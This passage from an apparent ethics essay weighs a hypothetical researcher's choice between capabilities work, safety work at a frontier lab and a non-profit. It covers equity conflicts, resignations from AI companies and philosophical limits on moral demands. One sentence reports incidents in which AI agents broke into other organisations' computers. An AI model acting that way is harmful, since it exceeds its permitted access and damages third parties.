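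But unlike carbon emissions, the risk she adds and the risk she removes can't be measured. If her work raised the risk by 5 in a million, the offset would cost about $833,000 a year, more than she could give away in A while living on what C pays. Brooke Allen, who spent more than three decades on Wall Street, argued similarly that the people who turned mortgages into securities could not undo the harm even by giving away everything they had ever earned. The offset may also come too late, since Dana would start adding to the risk on her first day but might wait years to sell her shares.

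Bed nets would be a poor offset even if Dana could measure everything. A child in Malawi who is likely to catch malaria might gladly accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in return for a net, but a pensioner in Norway would bear the risk without getting a net. MacAskill defended harmful jobs by arguing that the people under threat would ask Sophie to take one if they understood the situation. That defence does not cover Dana, because the pensioner would not ask her to take A, however many children she saved.

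AI also harms particular people in ways that safety research can't repair. An illustrator who loses her work to an image generator doesn't get her income back when research lowers the risk of extinction. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5 percent of the company's shares, could pay specific groups of people directly. Paying workers who had lost their jobs to AI would be closer to compensation than giving to a malaria charity, though the workers might still have preferred to keep their jobs.

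An offset is also a weak defence if Dana could have helped without doing the harm. If a trading firm would pay her as much as the frontier company, she could fund the same safety research without adding to the risk. Everyone she would endanger in A, including the child in Malawi, would have good reason to prefer that she work at the trading firm.

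## Refusing equity, staying and leaving

If Dana takes offer B, safety research at the frontier company, she may one day have to tell her managers that a model is too dangerous to release. She may also have to decide whether she can keep working there. Her pay and her colleagues could distort her judgement in both cases.

### How a job can distort judgement

Suppose that $300,000 of her $700,000 annual pay comes from a $1.2 million share grant that vests evenly over four years. If a warning from her delayed a product and the share price fell by 5 percent, the grant would lose $60,000. If she left after a year, she would forfeit the unvested $900,000, or $2.7 million if the price had tripled. People call this kind of pay golden handcuffs, because leaving costs more the better the company does. Companies often make new grants before the old ones have vested, so she might never be able to leave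 without forfeiting some shares.

Few employees can move the share price, so most have more to fear from forfeiting shares than from lowering their value. How much they would forfeit depends on when they leave, not on how dangerous the work is. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. On those terms, $150,000 of Dana's shares would vest on a single day. If she discovered something alarming a week before, she would be tempted to wait, and after that she would have another vesting date to wait for.

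A large salary can trap her too. If she takes on a mortgage that only a frontier company's pay will cover, she will find it hard to believe any argument for leaving.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how colleagues who share one view influence each other. He worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and eventually led a research infrastructure team. The company's case for building frontier models depends partly on the belief that its competitors would act less responsibly. An employee who began to trust those competitors would have to wonder whether the work was doing harm, and Zarkesh thinks this is especially uncomfortable for people who see themselves as altruists. He had doubts about the company before he resigned, but he recognised how much motivated reasoning he had done only after he left.

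Jacob Coxon noticed something similar in his four months there. He told Mills that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Still, people who leave don't necessarily see more clearly. Zarkesh became surer of his doubts during hundreds of conversations with outsiders, including staff at rival companies, who may have their own biases.

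### The dispute over equity

When Joe Carlsmith announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, readers argued about whether he should accept its shares. One objected that people who help judge whether an AI system is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. For a similar reason, auditors aren't allowed to own shares in the companies they audit.

An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company replied that this hardly affected their decisions. The employee had argued internally for measures that would cost Anthropic money, and couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares at the time. Other pressures seemed far stronger, such as friendships at work, a secure and prestigious job, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. The shares could also pay for a great deal of good.

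Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them. That is true, but it doesn't show that the shares had any influence in this case, and neither side can settle the matter by introspection.

The critics argued more persuasively that evidence about AI risk is ambiguous. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent higher chance of surviving. He may well mean it, but nobody will offer him that trade. He is more likely to see a test result that could indicate either a serious danger or a badly designed test. An honest person could easily favour the second explanation if the first would cost her a million dollars.

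Even if colleagues bias people more than shares do, shares could still make the bias worse. Both push in the same direction, so someone surrounded by believers has more reason not to profit from agreeing with them. For this reason, one of Carlsmith's readers thought employees should refuse shares and also plan for the influence of the people around them.

Owning shares may make a safety researcher more persuasive inside the company, because she can tell her colleagues that a delay will cost her as much as it costs them. Outsiders are more suspicious, since many think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon addressed this suspicion when he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

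Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate, but also for his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later projects. He planned to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably, and to reconsider if he gained more influence over the company. This is a reasonable plan for a newcomer. Its weakness is that he would be reconsidering just when the shares might be worth far more.

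### Refusal, pledges and cash

Dana could refuse the shares, pledge them all to charity, or ask for cash instead:

| Remedy | Who gains if the share price rises? | What does she lose by leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the shares | Neither Dana nor her charities | A $400,000 salary |
| Irrevocably pledge them all | Her charities | A $400,000 salary, and the unvested part of her gift |
| Take cash of equal value | Neither Dana nor her charities | A $700,000 salary |

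Refusing the equity is the simplest remedy, and Dana would still earn twice what offer C pays. But the company would keep $300,000 a year that she could have given away, and refusing wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he gave several reasons why she had not given up all her shares, including that they carry important voting rights and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife runs even if she owned none of it. A researcher whose husband and closest friends own shares has a milder version of the same problem.

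If Dana irrevocably pledges her shares, she can't get rich from them, but she may still want the price to rise. Suppose she has promised $1,000,000 in shares to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $5,000. If the price falls by 20 percent, the charity will save 40 fewer people. She might be more willing to excuse a doubtful test result for their sake than for her own, and less likely to suspect herself of bias. If she pledges only a quarter of her shares, the most that Anthropic will match for newer staff, she will also keep a large personal stake.

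Cash does more to protect her judgement about a particular model, because she would earn the same whether or not the company released it. She could still get used to earning $700,000 a year. Carlsmith worried that if only safety staff gave up their shares without compensation, capabilities jobs would pay much more and attract researchers who might have worked on safety. Replacing the shares with cash of equal value avoids this, but the company has to find the money.

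People who decide whether a model is safe enough to release should therefore be paid in cash. If their employer won't agree, they should refuse the shares, as an auditor would have to. Dana's research would affect such decisions only occasionally, so she may accept shares as long as she declares them whenever she gives an opinion on a release.

### Why people have left

Dana must leave if the company will give her only work that would be wrong to do, or if she can keep her job only by hiding a serious danger. She faces a harder decision if her own research is still useful but she has lost confidence in the company. A person can sometimes act rightly at a company that does net harm, so losing confidence doesn't by itself oblige her to leave.

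The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would get one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left because his reason for joining no longer applied. In a 1985 essay he recalled why others had stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

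Rotblat gave up his part in the most important physics project of his time. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so his departure gave them no reason to question their own work. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima the following August. Rotblat turned to medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

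Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer believed it would act responsibly as it approached AI as capable as people. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company, and he refused. Under golden handcuffs, an employee who leaves usually loses only pay they haven't yet earned, but OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. He kept his equity because OpenAI dropped the practice in May.

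Agreements like this also mislead the public. While OpenAI was using them, outsiders couldn't infer much from how few former employees complained. Anyone who thinks experts owe the public candour has a strong reason not to sign one.

Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma resigned in the same week of February 2026. Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that advertisers could manipulate people by using what they tell chatbots about their illnesses and relationships, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently defended the advertisements as a way to keep access free. Because Hitzig's objection was specific, Altman could answer it and readers could compare the two arguments.

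Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in a public letter when he quit that the company's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he hoped to study poetry. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained that Sharma gave no specifics. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* joked that perhaps his shares had just vested. There was no evidence for that, but people will suspect it of anyone who leaves after several years with a vague warning.

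They couldn't suspect it of Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he is leaving the industry altogether. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. Fortune (2026) quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who objected that Coxon had revealed no secret wrongdoing. That objection is fair if one judges him as a whistleblower, but a person can be justified in refusing to take part in a race because of where he thinks it will lead, even if he has no secret wrongdoing to reveal.

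Zarkesh left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. If his first grant vested evenly over four years, he forfeited a little over half of it. In his letter, published about three months later, he argued that the company had accelerated the race and that its distrust of competitors and China had made cooperation harder. He also praised it for letting in outside evaluators, delaying a large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

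### Staying and speaking

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks agreed with much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Marks said he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. He said the nearest thing to a plan was to make AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align current systems.

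Zeteo responded skeptically, asking whether it wasn't Hubinger's own job to come up with a plan. That is unfair to someone working on a problem that nobody has solved. But anyone who says publicly that their employer may help kill everyone owes the public an explanation of how their own work makes this less likely. Marks gave one, but a capabilities researcher would find it much harder, and being frank about the danger wouldn't make their work any safer.

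Employees who stay can confirm what a departing colleague says, and the public may believe them more readily because they haven't fallen out with the company. Two days after Coxon resigned, Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views and the Coxon post it quoted had 24.1 million, according to figures Zeteo reproduced. But Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and might not have reached so many people if Coxon had stayed.

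Employees can also speak out together. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to slow automated AI development deliberately, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. The letter had 1,134 signatories by the end of that day and later more than 1,300.

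Signing can't have taken much courage for most of them, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatures on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*, almost a quarter of the total. Some of those people may have feared for their careers, though others may simply have disliked publicity.

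The signatories also asked for less than Coxon did. They wanted tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A researcher could consistently sign and continue to train larger models.

But a joint letter, unlike a lone resignation, lets employees find out how many others agree with them. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI gave this reason for signing another letter, about military uses of AI. They believed the US government was trying to divide the companies, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If Dana would refuse some kind of work only alongside her colleagues, she needs to know whether they would refuse it too.

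### Whether leaving changes anything

Coxon's warning reached far more people than earlier ones. Jan Leike gave a nearly identical warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts only 6.1 million views for it and about 1 million for Sharma's. Politicians responded to Coxon within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British member of Parliament proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development.

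Not all of this was due to what Coxon gave up. Lichtenberg points out that voters had turned against data centres by September, when 64 percent of Americans in one poll opposed building them rapidly. That made people more willing to believe bad news about AI companies. A claim can also spread because people keep hearing it from one another, whether or not it is true. Coxon also had support from current staff, which would have helped anyone, whatever they had given up.

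The cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears mostly about people who publicize their departures. Landymore mentions Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI quietly after accusing it in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm. The public hears even less about employees who stay and persuade a company to cancel something dangerous, since that usually remains confidential. Nobody can compare the success rates of leaving and staying without counting both groups.

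Even when a company changes course, it is hard to tell why. Anthropic made the changes that Zarkesh praises in the same year as the July letter, Coxon's resignation and several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Kokotajlo's case is clearer, because he objected to a particular agreement and OpenAI stopped enforcing it. But journalists had obtained the documents, and other former employees had also complained.

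The example of the Manhattan Project is no more encouraging for those who stay. Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, stayed and organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Seventy scientists signed it, but President Truman apparently never saw it.

Dana therefore shouldn't leave a useful and permissible job in the hope of causing a sensation, or stay in a wrongful one in the hope of changing the company. She has much better evidence about her daily work than about how either choice would affect the industry.

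### Conditions for leaving

Because a job can change her standards, Dana should decide before she starts what would make her leave. She could write down, for instance, that she will quit if the company keeps her on capabilities work for more than three months or stops her from telling the government about a serious danger.

Zarkesh's account of Anthropic shows why it helps to have this in writing. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating progress, and later came to consider faster progress towards self-improving AI desirable. An employee who compared each policy only with the previous one might accept every change without ever asking whether she would have joined a company with the final policy.

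The most important conditions are hard to specify in writing. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, once said that no particular level of capability would make him halt development at an AI company. He would refuse to take part if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would have to judge what a pause could achieve. Dana will have the same difficulty with her list. She can also rewrite it, much as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, so she should keep the original and note her reason for every change.

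She should set a date to review the list, perhaps after six months and then once a year, but not just before shares vest. At each review, she could ask whether she would accept the job if it were first offered to her today. A fixed date makes it harder to put the question off indefinitely, but it could also give her an excuse to ignore a problem until the next review. If one of her conditions is met before then, she has to act on it without waiting.

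An outside adviser can notice changes that Dana can't. The adviser should own no AI shares, have a copy of the list, and be willing to ask awkward questions. But Dana may not be free to reveal the facts that matter most, and a friend may be too kind to press her. She might also choose someone who already agrees with her. Two advisers who disagree about frontier companies would be better than one, and she could ask a lawyer what she is allowed to disclose.

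Finally, she needs to be able to afford to leave. If she spends $10,000 a month, savings of $120,000 would give her a year to find other work. She should count unvested shares as worth nothing in her financial plans, and ask before she joins whether the company will want her to sign a non-disparagement agreement when she leaves. Dana can follow this advice easily, but not everyone can. A researcher with large debts may need years of the company's pay before she can afford to leave, and one whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country as well. Savings also can't make up for the friends a researcher would lose by leaving.

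These precautions would work best together. If one of her conditions is met, Dana should leave unless her advisers agree that her reasons for staying would have convinced her before she joined. This rule could make her give up a job just when she is most useful, for example during an emergency when the company needs everyone who understands a dangerous model. Her advisers could let her stay until the emergency is over, provided she names the day she will leave.

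Suppose the company moves her in January to help train a larger model, and her manager says it will take a few weeks. She is still doing it in April, and $75,000 of her shares will vest in May. The limit on her list is three months, so she should ask at once to return to safety research, and resign in April if the answer is no.

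## How much can be demanded of one person

If Dana takes offer C, safety research at the non-profit, she will earn a fifth of what offer A pays, and on Singer's principle she would still have to give some of it away. Many philosophers think morality can't require this much of anyone. If they are right, it may be morally good for her to do safety research but not required.

The harm in A complicates the question, so suppose that a trading firm also offers her $1,000,000 a year for harmless work. Taking C instead would cost her the same $800,000 a year, but no moral constraint rules out the trading job. She wants to know whether she may take it and keep the money.

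### The demandingness objection

Philosophers usually raise the demandingness objection against act consequentialism, which always requires the act with the best results. Tim Mulgan imagines a person called Affluent, who has already given a lot to charity and now buys expensive theatre tickets instead of giving more. A consequentialist has to say that Affluent acts wrongly, and many people find that unreasonable. They think a moral person should have room for family, friends and projects that help nobody in particular.

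Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, denies that demandingness can be the basic reason for rejecting consequentialism. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Most people say Joe may refuse because the sacrifice is so large. But if he refuses, Sally loses her life, which is a larger loss than a kidney. If only the size of the loss mattered, she would have the stronger complaint. People who side with Joe must already believe that a loss someone is required to bear to help others counts for more than a loss someone suffers because they aren't helped. Consequentialists deny this, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove.

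Someone might reply that a consequentialist's sacrifices never stop, whereas Joe gives up a kidney once. Sobel answers that hunger and disease don't stop either. He also builds on a point Shelly Kagan made about ordinary morality. Sally mustn't kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even though she will die without it, and hardly anyone calls that rule too demanding.

Sobel, in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, still accepts this argument. The argument leaves open whether Joe must give up the kidney, because there may be other grounds for treating harming people differently from failing to help them. But Dana can't defend the trading job just by pointing to the $800,000. She has to explain why her loss should count for more than the losses of the people she could have helped. She also can't rely on a strong feeling that C asks too much. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness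 objection*, argues that the causes of such feelings make them unreliable, and well-paid people have an obvious motive to feel this way.

Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, thinks Sobel's reply is much weaker when the people who need help haven't been born. Almost anything that changes the distant future also changes who will live in it. If Dana does nothing and the future is worse, the people living then can't complain that she made them worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. No future person is in quite Sally's position. But a catastrophe in the next few decades would also kill people alive now, who are in that position.

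### Four ways to set a limit

Samuel Scheffler would let people give extra weight to their own interests. In a simplified version of his view that Mogensen uses, an act is required only if it maximizes

own wellbeing + (everyone else's wellbeing ÷ k),

where k is some number greater than 1. Suppose that losing $800,000 a year would be a tenth as bad for Dana as losing her life. By her central estimate, she would save 14,000 expected lives at C, so she may refuse it only if k is above 14,000 ÷ 0.1 = 140,000. Someone who gave herself that much weight could also refuse to run a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying to rescue 100 people, which seems too selfish. By her lowest estimate, she would save only 10 lives, and any k above 100 would excuse her. That is much easier to defend.

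Kagan objected that Scheffler's formula treats harming people the same as failing to help them. If Dana's work in A would cause an expected 8,000 deaths, any k above 80,000 would let her do it for the money. Scheffler's permission therefore needs a separate constraint against doing harm.

Liam Murphy objects to consequentialism because it unfairly makes conscientious people do more when others do less. He would require each person to sacrifice only as much as she would have to if everyone did their part from now on. Suppose 100,000 people could do good safety research and the field needs 20,000 at a time. If they took turns, each would owe eight years of a forty-year career. Dana could spend eight years at C and then join the trading firm, even if nobody replaced her.

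Dana's share depends on whom she counts as sharing the duty. *Puzzling Conditional Obligations* (2021), a blog post, argues that when we ask what people in a position to do some good owe, we should also consider people who could get into that position. If another 100,000 physicists and engineers could retrain, Dana would owe only four years. But Cholbi, whose fair-share view comes from Murphy, thinks that happy and prosperous people and those with more professional opportunities probably owe larger shares, so Dana might owe more than the average.

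Murphy's limit is hard to accept when the extra help requires little sacrifice. If two children are drowning and the only other adult nearby walks away, your fair share is one child, but nearly everyone thinks you must go back for the other. Murphy would say that the second rescue was the other adult's duty. He deserves blame for leaving, but you still shouldn't let the child drown. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people will shirk if they know that others must cover for them, but Dana's refusal would hardly discourage shirking among researchers who have never heard of her. Someone who stops after eight hard years can appeal to fairness more plausibly than someone who never starts.

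Garrett Cullity argues in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) that we save people's lives partly so that they can enjoy friendships, bring up children and achieve things they care about. If it were wrong for anyone to pursue these goods, a person's need for help in getting them would be a poor reason to help her. Cullity concludes that people may keep the goods that make lives worth saving, but should choose a cheaper version if it would be just as good. Dana may therefore keep her friends, her evenings and some absorbing work. But she can have all of these on $200,000 a year, so she has little claim to the other $800,000 under Cullity's limit. She would have a much stronger case against C if it meant moving to a country where she knew nobody.

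Cullity's argument shows that there is nothing wrong with friendship in general, but a person might still have to miss a friend's wedding to save a stranger's life.

Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, objected that utilitarianism requires a person to abandon the projects at the centre of her life whenever other people's interests outweigh them. Suppose Dana has spent ten years building a translation system for her grandmother's dying language. Williams's argument gives her a strong reason to finish it, but no reason to join the trading firm unless trading is what she lives for. Sobel adds that this kind of appeal is persuasive only if the project leaves other people without help, rather than harming them. If Dana's lifelong ambition were to build the world's most powerful model, that ambition wouldn't excuse her if building it endangered everyone.

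### Losing income and losing wellbeing

How bad it is to lose $800,000 a year depends on how much a person has left. Economists often represent the value of spending c dollars a year as

u(c) = c^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η),

where η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When η is 1, they use the logarithm of c instead, and equal percentage changes matter equally. Dana's fall from $1,000,000 to $200,000 would then be as bad as another person's fall from $20,000 to $4,000, which is hard to believe. When η is 2, her loss is only as bad as that person's losing about $1,500. Partha Dasgupta, an economist whom Mogensen discusses, suggests a value between 2 and 4.

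A single person who earns $200,000 before tax is almost certainly among the richest 1 percent of adults in the world, even after adjusting for differences in prices. For Dana, the loss would mainly mean a smaller house and a later retirement. She might also have to give up some projects, such as starting her own laboratory. Sobel allows that people can reasonably care about their projects out of proportion to what these add to their wellbeing, so losing them would be a better objection to C than having a smaller house.

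Other researchers would lose far more by making the same choice. Ravi supports a partner, two children and a brother whose care costs $120,000 a year. After paying for that care, he would have $80,000 before tax for the rest of the family if he took offer C. That gives him a good excuse for refusing C, but if he also has offer B, safety research at the frontier company for $700,000, he can't use the same excuse to refuse all safety research.

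Mei's right to stay in the country depends on her employer. If the non-profit can't sponsor her visa, she might have to leave her home, and her partner might have to give up a career. She would then lose some of the goods Cullity wants to protect, however much money she had saved. She could still look for safety research at an employer that can sponsor her.

Paul has spent a year trying to do safety research and is bad at it, so he has no duty to continue. Cholbi thinks people who can't find a job that lets them do their fair share should try to do it through volunteering or charity instead. If Paul earns $1,000,000 at the trading firm, he may have a duty to donate a great deal of money.

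### Whether enormous stakes override these limits

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that what we ought to do depends mainly on the far future, because so many people could live in it. Their conclusion doesn't depend on consequentialism. They offer this argument, where a prerogative is a permission to put one's own interests first:

1. When the stakes are very high, there are no serious moral constraints and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
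2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The argument for the first premise uses wartime examples. In a war, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives, although they could refuse all of this in peacetime. The premise still leaves room for some absolute permissions, such as saving your own child. It also doesn't justify atrocities, because serious constraints would rule them out. *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the principle extremely modest and compares it with the common view that high enough stakes can override even the most serious constraints.

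Greaves and MacAskill consider career choice one of the clearest cases for the second premise. They accept that a useful career may involve sacrifices, but don't think these come close to what an absolute permission would protect. That is persuasive about most of Dana's pay, but less so about Ravi or a researcher who would have to abandon the work she loves. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a firm limit on the total sacrifice morality can require, the vast majority of people in rich countries are nowhere near it.

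One objection is that the argument adds up tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people. Dana's 14,000 expected lives come from lowering each person's chance of dying by 1.75 in a million. To someone who would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, Dana's whole career is worth $17.50. Across eight billion people, that comes to $140 billion, if everyone could afford to pay. But some philosophers reject adding benefits this way. They deny, for instance, that a person must give up her life to prevent millions of headaches, and they could deny that Dana must give up $800,000 a year for benefits worth $17.50 each. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with such views, and that its supporters would do better to argue against those views than to try to accommodate them.

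Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier makes hardly any difference to any other individual's safety, yet he may have a duty to enlist. The example is strong, but fighting would not require the soldier to leave identifiable people to die, while choosing AI safety over bed nets might require that of a donor. The example also counts against Dana's excuse, because people would lose their lives, not $17.50, if she stayed at the trading firm and a catastrophe followed that her research would have prevented.

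Another of Mogensen's papers, *Staking our future*, rejects the principle about high stakes and argues that the non-identity problem is another reason we can't infer what we ought to do from what is best for the future. Greaves and MacAskill answer that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though most of its victims haven't been born and climate policy will affect who they are. Dana doesn't need to settle this dispute, because her estimate of 14,000 lives counts only people alive now.

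If Dana does count future people, some of the limits no longer restrict what morality can demand of her at all. Humanity could have 10^16 future members if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1.75 in a million would then save 17.5 billion expected lives. Scheffler's k would have to exceed 175 billion to excuse her from C. With that much weight on her own interests, she could refuse to run a 5 percent risk of dying to save everyone now alive. Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion with other numbers, and thinks no plausible weight on our own interests could excuse us from making sacrifices for the far future.

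He finds that Murphy's limit does no better. In the fight against poverty, each person would have less to do if everyone helped. But if future generations do their part to prevent extinction, humanity will survive longer, which makes lowering the risk today more valuable. Previous generations might have left us safer if they had been more careful, but that doesn't reduce our share, because Murphy considers only what people do from now on.

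High stakes can't override Cullity's and Williams's limits in the same way, because neither limit relies on a number. But if these limits meant that Dana never had to miss a friend's wedding, even to save everyone alive, they would be as hard to believe as a k of 175 billion. They are more plausible as protection against ordinary demands.

### Tiny probabilities and unknowable effects

All these expected lives come from a very small chance of preventing a very large disaster. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call it fanaticism to sacrifice almost anything for a minute chance of an enormous gain, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that this is one of the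 points where their argument is most likely to fail.

They point out that fanaticism is difficult to avoid completely. A series of gambles could begin with a guaranteed benefit, with each new gamble offering a far larger prize but a very slightly lower chance of winning. Someone who prefers the guaranteed benefit to the last gamble must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because of a trivial drop in probability.

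Greaves and MacAskill also observe that sensible people act on small probabilities. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls a cyclist a fanatic for wearing a helmet. By her central estimate, Dana would be acting on a slightly larger probability. By her lowest estimate, she would lower the risk of extinction by only about one in 800 million, which is close to the benefit of wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive. They doubt that such a small benefit is why people wear seat belts on short drives.

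But a helmet costs very little. The cyclist example shows that a one in a million chance can be worth some trouble, not that a person must give up $800,000 a year for it. The worry about fanaticism therefore has some force in Dana's case, and more for a small donor. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. At that rate, a gift of $10,000 would lower it by only one in 100 billion.

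One objection is that nobody can tell whether an attempt to help the far future will do any good. Even a shopping trip may change who is born centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill think we can ignore such effects when we compare everyday choices, because we have no reason to expect them to favour one choice over another. Safety research is different because it is intended to help the far future, and they think it is too pessimistic to assume that such research is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

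The harder worry is that we are missing something important. A person in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because he couldn't have known how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can allow for unknown possibilities in our estimates and still choose what looks best now. They think no reasonable person would put the benefits of reducing AI risk low enough to defeat their argument. To get an estimate for AI safety spending as low as 0.001 lives per $100, which is less than bed nets achieve, they had to assume only 10^14 future people, a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe, and a reduction of only 0.001 percent of that chance from $1 billion in spending.

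Their reply works better for the field as a whole than for a particular job. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and may have brought dangerous AI closer, so one could reasonably suspect that some safety jobs do no good. If Dana can't tell whether a job would help or harm, it is hard to see how morality could require her to give up most of her income for it. She would have a much weaker excuse if the job were to protect a dangerous model from theft.

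### A short critical period

People accept heavier demands in an emergency partly because emergencies end. A doctor may have to work every weekend during an epidemic, but not for the rest of her career. Cholbi thinks Gina, the biochemist in his example, may refuse to lobby for a life-saving drug, but he concedes that requiring this might be reasonable if she had to put her own interests aside only once. If the next five years will decide whether AI is safe, C would cost Dana $4 million in salary over those years, rather than $32 million over a forty-year career, and she could then return to whatever work she liked best.

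Elizabeth Ashford used a similar idea to answer Williams. She argued that the world is in a constant emergency, because some people always face death or destitution and richer people can always help them. On her account, morality is extremely demanding only because the world is in such a bad state.

Mogensen argues that demands on consequentialists could be just as heavy in good times. He describes a simple economic model in which everybody in a generation is equally rich. The share of its output that each generation should save for its descendants is about

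(r − δ) ÷ (η × r),

where r is the return on savings and δ is the chance of extinction in each period. If r is 4 percent, δ is 0.1 percent and η is 1, people should save 97.5 percent. At that rate, Dana would keep $5,000 of her $200,000 salary. The figure falls to about 49 percent if η is 2, and more realistic models can lower it further. Even so, half of everyone's income would be a lot to ask in a world without poverty.

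Someone who asks for a special effort during a critical period should therefore say when the period will end. Dana could commit to C for five years and then reconsider. If the non-profit announced a new critical period every two years, she should treat the job as an ordinary career, with the usual limits on what it can demand of her.

The comparison with war is also imperfect because a government at war can tax and conscript its citizens, so they share the burden, while Dana would have to volunteer as her former classmates grew rich. She could fairly resent them, but the people at risk would need her help just as much.

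### Marrying a stranger for a good cause

An emergency also tests Cholbi's comparison between choosing a career and choosing a spouse. Truman wouldn't have to share his life with Stella even in wartime. But in 1935 the poet W. H. Auden married Erika Mann, a German writer he hardly knew, so that she could get a British passport. They never lived together. Mann had a much better claim on an unmarried man's help than Stella has, because he could help her without giving up what matters most in a marriage.

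The shared life is what most deserves protection in a marriage, rather than the certificate, and the career equivalent is the daily work and the kind of person it makes you, rather than the employer or the pay. Dana would still spend her days on machine learning at C, so the comparison with marriage justifies protecting little of what she would lose. A composer who retrained as a safety researcher would lose much more, and has a far better reason to refuse. Even the composer might owe a year or two in a real emergency, since she could go back to music afterwards, whereas people usually intend to stay married.

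### Duties that depend on a sacrifice

Suppose Dana is free to join the trading firm and keep the money. She may still act wrongly if she gives it up in a way that does much less good than the same sacrifice could have done. Derek Parfit (1996) gave an early example. You can save a stranger's arm by making a great sacrifice, and you may refuse. But if the same sacrifice could save both of his arms, it seems wrong to save only one.

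Joe Horton developed this into the all or nothing problem. Suppose two children will die unless you help. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or both. It seems permissible to do nothing but wrong to save only one. But if you should always choose a permissible act over a wrong one, then you should let both children die rather than save one, which can't be right.

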